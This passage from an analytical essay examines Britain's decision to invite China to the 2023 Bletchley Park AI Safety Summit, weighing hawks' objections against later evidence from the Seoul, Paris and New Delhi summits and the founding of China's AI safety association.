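Most of the accounts fit this reading. eNCA, a South African broadcaster, reported that China was not invited to the "more sensitive discussions" on the second day, which is accurate if it refers to Sunak's sessions. Forrest and Devlin reported that China would miss the second day, and they counted Donelan's meetings as part of that day. Their report contradicts the Chinese ministry's statement, so either their information was wrong or the plan changed in the final week.

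The British government never publicly settled the dispute over the invitation. UK Parliament's *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (2023), the written account that the science department sent to Parliament on 9 November, did not mention China.

Reuters suggested other possible reasons for Wu's absence from the public events: Wu was junior to the other participants, and Britain may have wanted to present a united front when China had not backed the testing agreement. The Chinese ministry would not say why China had not backed it. It is unclear whether Britain asked China to do so, since Sunak described the agreement in *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit* (2023) as one between AI companies and "like-minded governments".

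The arrangement let the allies talk without Chinese officials listening, which met the objection about candour. It also kept China out of the session on testing new models for national security risks, probably the most sensitive subject of the two days. But testing is part of safety, which Camrose had said Britain would discuss with everyone while keeping innovations for its allies. He had also said that the world could not risk a separate Chinese method. On the second day, Britain and its allies agreed on their own method without China.

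## Where the two sides differed and what the evidence shows

In his closing speech on 2 November, Sunak said "both were wrong" of the critics who had said "we shouldn't even invite China" and those who had thought Britain could never get an agreement with Beijing.

China's signature on the Bletchley Declaration refutes those who thought it would never agree to anything, but it is much weaker evidence against those who opposed the invitation. Truss had predicted that China would ignore whatever it signed, and Duncan Smith had said that engagement made Britain look weak, which could both be true even though China signed.

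### Could China break the Bletchley Declaration?

The signatories mostly agreed on a description. In the UK Government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), they accept that frontier models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", by design or by accident, and that nobody fully understands what the models can do. Much of the rest consists of things they "affirm", "recognise", "welcome" or "note". They "resolve" to do only four things:

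- work together, through existing international forums, towards safe and "human-centric" AI
- step up cooperation on frontier risks, in order to identify them, understand them and "as appropriate act"
- support an international network of research on frontier AI safety
- keep up a global dialogue and continue safety research.

The commitments in the Bletchley Declaration come with no deadlines, measurable targets, inspectors or penalties. The signatories planned to build safety policies at home, while "recognising our approaches may differ based on national circumstances". A government could do almost nothing and still comply. *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 2*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, calls the declaration "a statement of intent".

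A hawk might reply that China was in breach as soon as it signed, because the signatories had affirmed that AI should be used responsibly and that the protection of human rights "needs to be addressed". Sihao Huang, an AI governance researcher at Oxford, told Henshall that China's use of computer vision for domestic surveillance was "perhaps somewhat counter to the values" it endorses in international agreements. The complaint is fair, but Beijing can easily answer it by citing the clause about national circumstances, and the signatories appointed nobody to settle such disputes. The word "surveillance" does not appear in the declaration, which is consistent with the worry that hosts who wanted China's signature would avoid the subject, although a summit on frontier models might have left it out anyway.

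One promise from the summit was specific enough to check. Sunak said that every country had committed to nominate experts for the report on the science of AI, which the Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio agreed to chair. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety*, a Carnegie Endowment paper (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025), records that Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences served on the report's expert advisory panel. China therefore seems to have kept this promise. Doing so required very little of Beijing, so it is weak evidence of how China would treat a more demanding promise.

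China was not part of the separate agreement on testing models, which would have been a harder test of its commitment. Britain and its allies made that agreement with ten AI developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the French company Mistral. According to the UK government, the participating governments recognised a growing role in ensuring external evaluation of frontier models developed in their countries. They also planned to share the results, where it was safe, with other countries where companies would deploy the models. This wording is also soft, but one can at least ask whether an outside body tested a given model before its release. The agreement gives no basis for asking this of China, which did not join it.

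China's signature and later conduct therefore do not show whether Truss's prediction was right. Testing it would take a promise that required China to give up something valuable and that others could verify, such as withholding a model once it reached an agreed level of danger.

Experts disagreed about how such a test would go. Bill Drexel, of the Center for a New American Security, told Henshall that American diplomats often complain that China "chronically subordinates" shared problems, such as climate change and space debris, to its rivalry with the United States. Robert Trager, of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, was more hopeful, citing the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, on which the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated despite bad relations.

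Trager's example is encouraging only for agreements to keep dangerous technology away from others. Both superpowers wanted to keep nuclear weapons from other countries and gained from doing so. An agreement to keep AI-designed bioweapons away from terrorists would be similar. Truss's warning matters most for agreements that require countries to slow down their own AI industries, which the nuclear example doesn't cover.

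At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 AI companies pledged to publish frameworks for measuring the risks of their frontier models before the next summit, according to the UK Government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. China's Zhipu AI was one of them, and two more Chinese developers, 01.AI and MiniMax, joined the commitments in 2025. A company that missed the deadline would have broken its word, but Truss was talking about the Chinese state.

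### Did attendance expose anything secret?

There seems to be no official finding or credible press report of Chinese espionage at Bletchley Park, or of later spying that began with a contact made there. This is only modestly reassuring, because the public did not learn of the arrests of Cash and Berry for six months, and a government that discovered a leak at its own summit would have had strong reasons to keep it secret. If a delegate met an engineer in November 2023 and somebody else approached that engineer two years later, probably nobody would connect the approach to the summit.

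It is easier to judge how much there was to find out at the summit. As planned, the UK government published summaries of the first day's roundtables that same day. China did not take part in the session on testing models.

China's later progress is not evidence of a leak either. Singer and colleagues treat R1, a reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, as confirmation that China had become globally competitive at the frontier. But Chinese companies were already investing heavily in catching up before the summit, and they are unlikely to have learned how to build models from a two-day discussion of risks.

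Ciaran Martin, who attended the first day, argued in the Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists* that excluding China from global discussions would not slow its AI development. By the same reasoning, including China for two days probably did little to speed up that development.

A prosecution or a statement from MI5 could settle the matter in the hawks' favour, as could evidence from AI companies that strangers had approached an unusually large number of the staff they sent to Bletchley Park. No such report has appeared in three years, which makes a large loss of secrets slightly less likely but hardly changes the likelihood of a small one.

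The espionage argument has more force against technical cooperation that might follow a summit than against the summit itself, because people learn far more about a dangerous model by testing it together than by discussing it. In *How the UK Should Engage China at AI's Frontier*, Singer (2024) supported inviting China but wanted Britain to examine any technical exchange on AI safety carefully, in case it improved China's AI capabilities.

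### Did Beijing gain standing, and did Britain look weak?

Chinese state media gave Duncan Smith some support. On the eve of the summit, the Global Times published *UK inviting China to AI summit shows Beijing's indispensable significance* (2023), which gave the impression that Britain needed China more than China needed the summit. In it, Shen Yi of Fudan University said that the event might lose all its significance if China stayed away, and that Britain lagged far behind China and the United States in AI. The article also cited a broker's estimate that Chinese companies had launched at least 130 large language models, 40% of the world's total.

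The same article casts doubt on the idea that Beijing saw the invitation as a prize. The Chinese experts it quoted expected little from the summit. One of them, Qin An, objected to reports that Britain might exclude Chinese officials from half of it, and accused "like-minded" countries of forming a "small circle" around the United States. The restrictions evidently made the invitation less flattering to Beijing, although they also made it easier to defend in London.

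China did use the summit as a platform for its views. Its delegation urged a bigger role for developing countries in governing AI, according to Xinhua's *China calls for AI safety cooperation at summit* (2023). The Global Times' *China, US, UK sign declaration to lay groundwork for AI global governance* reports that Wu Zhaohui offered to "contribute China's wisdom" to an international framework. Drexel noticed that two points in Wu's speech touched on disputes with Washington. Wu defended the open release of AI models, from which China benefits, and said that all nations had the right to develop and use AI, which Drexel took as a reference to American chip controls.

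On 11 November the Chinese ambassador, Zheng Zeguang, published an article in The Times promoting Xi Jinping's Global AI Governance Initiative (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Chinese Ambassador to the UK Zheng Zeguang Publishes an Article* (2023)).

But Xi had launched that initiative in October, at a forum of China's own, and could have promoted it without Britain's help. It is still central to Beijing's account. Ma (2025) credited it with "providing a blueprint and direction for global AI governance" in *Remarks by H.E. Ma Zhaoxu Deputy Minister of Foreign Affairs*, delivered that July. Singer found that Chinese leaders also repeatedly praised Bletchley's role, so they seem to have valued the summit. They probably did gain some standing from it, but not much.

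Independent assessments of Britain's position were mostly favourable. Before the summit, Chatham House acknowledged that the invitation might seem to contradict Britain's warnings about China. But it thought China's presence could help Britain assert itself in AI governance, particularly because several G7 leaders were staying away. Singer called the invitation "politically challenging but ultimately correct", partly because it let Britain act as a bridge between Washington and Beijing. Cuéllar (2023), in *The UK AI Safety Summit Opened a New Chapter in AI Diplomacy*, also called the event a step forward but conceded that the British had not come close to solving every policy problem.

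Gill, writing for the Institute for Government, was less flattering, saying that other countries had "humoured as much as embraced" Britain's hopes of leading the world on AI and might not do so again. Gill's reasons were that the United States had promoted its own AI policy just before the summit, most of the leading companies were American, and Britain had left the EU's larger trading bloc. These reasons had little to do with China's attendance.

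Martin's opinion is harder for the hawks to dismiss because he once ran the National Cyber Security Centre, whose advice lay behind the Huawei ban. His position shows that one can accept Truss's view of Huawei without accepting her view of the summit. He recognised the "horrific misuse of surveillance technology" in China, but thought that no set of rules could be called global unless Beijing signed it.

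These assessments have limits. Singer convenes talks between American and Chinese AI experts, and so has a professional interest in dialogue. More importantly, all of these writers were judging Britain's place in AI diplomacy, and they offer no evidence either way on Duncan Smith's worry about Chinese interference in Britain.

A rise in Chinese interference after November 2023 would not be enough to show that the invitation caused it, since the rise could have many other causes. Records of how Chinese officials interpreted the invitation would help, but Beijing is unlikely to publish them.

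### Did engagement change anything?

The Bletchley Park summit was the first of a series, and China has attended every summit since. It has signed some of the main statements but not others.

| Summit | Subject of the statement | China | UK | US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Risks of frontier AI | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| Seoul, May 2024 (ministers) | Thresholds for severe risks | Did not sign | Signed | Signed |
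| Paris, February 2025 | Inclusive and sustainable AI | Signed | Did not sign | Did not sign |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Access to AI, growth and social benefits | Signed | Signed | Signed |

The Seoul ministerial statement was more specific than the Bletchley Declaration. Its signatories agreed to develop shared thresholds for when a model's capabilities pose "severe risks", for example by helping people acquire chemical or biological weapons or by evading human oversight. The UK government said that China attended in person and took part in that day's discussions, but China is not among the 27 countries that signed alongside the EU. MLex's *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024) confirms that China was present but did not join the agreement.

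China's refusal to sign in Seoul, when the commitments became more precise, is evidence against ministers' hope that talking would bring the two sides together. It also slightly weakens Truss's argument, because a government that signs anything and then ignores it would have had no reason to refuse. The refusal suggests that Chinese officials see some disadvantage in signing, though Beijing may have had other objections.

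The positions reversed in Paris, where China signed a statement on AI but Britain and the United States did not, according to HRD's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI*. A British spokesperson complained that the text was not practical enough about global governance.

All three countries endorsed the New Delhi declaration, along with 87 others, including Russia and Iran (India's Ministry of External Affairs, 2026). The initiatives it lists are voluntary, and it contains no warning of catastrophic harm like the one in the Bletchley declaration. China's endorsement is therefore poor evidence that Beijing had moved closer to Britain on frontier risks.

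Developments in China give ministers a better case. In February 2025, on the sidelines of the Paris summit, Chinese institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which they presented as China's counterpart to the government AI safety institutes in Britain and elsewhere. It brings together Tsinghua University, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and several other bodies. At its launch it called for "early warning thresholds" for AI systems that might pose catastrophic or existential risks.

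Singer and colleagues, drawing on dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese-language documents, trace the association's international origins to Bletchley Park. They argue that including senior Chinese figures in forums such as the summit helped make AI safety a legitimate policy subject in China. The British and American institutes, announced around the time of the summit, then gave Chinese experts a model to follow.

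This is evidence of a link, but it supports holding the summit more clearly than inviting China. Britain and the United States could have set up their institutes without a Chinese delegation present, and Chinese experts could have copied them without attending. Chinese concern about AI risk also predated the summit. Chinese scientists had worried about catastrophic risks since the late 2010s, and the science ministry's 2021 ethical norms required that AI always remain under human control. Prominent Chinese academics signed a statement on extinction risk from AI in May 2023, before Sunak had announced the summit.

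The case for the invitation itself rests on Beijing's motives. Singer and colleagues think the Chinese government backed the association mainly because it wanted to take part in global discussions. If so, an invitation to join them was an incentive, and Britain was the first to offer one at this series of summits. If Sunak had excluded China, Beijing would have had less reason to support a body whose main job is to talk to foreign institutes. This is plausible, but showing that the invitation was decisive would take testimony or documents from the officials who approved the association.

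The association's existence also does not mean that Chinese models are safer. In mid-2025 it appeared to have no dedicated staff or budget, whereas the British institute started with £50 million a year and more than 100 staff. Some of the association's members tested models, but the association itself did not, and Singer and colleagues found that it had not yet produced substantial safety policy in China.

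Other Chinese bodies had gone somewhat further by then. Seventeen companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, had signed safety commitments drawn up by an industry alliance under the guidance of the industry ministry. Singer and colleagues describe these as a domestic version of the commitments companies made in Seoul, so foreign examples had some influence. In April 2025 the Communist Party's Politburo held a study session on AI, and the official account of it included a call for systems of "technical monitoring, risk warning, and emergency response". The Politburo also had domestic reasons for concern, because an accident with a Chinese model would be most likely to harm people in China.
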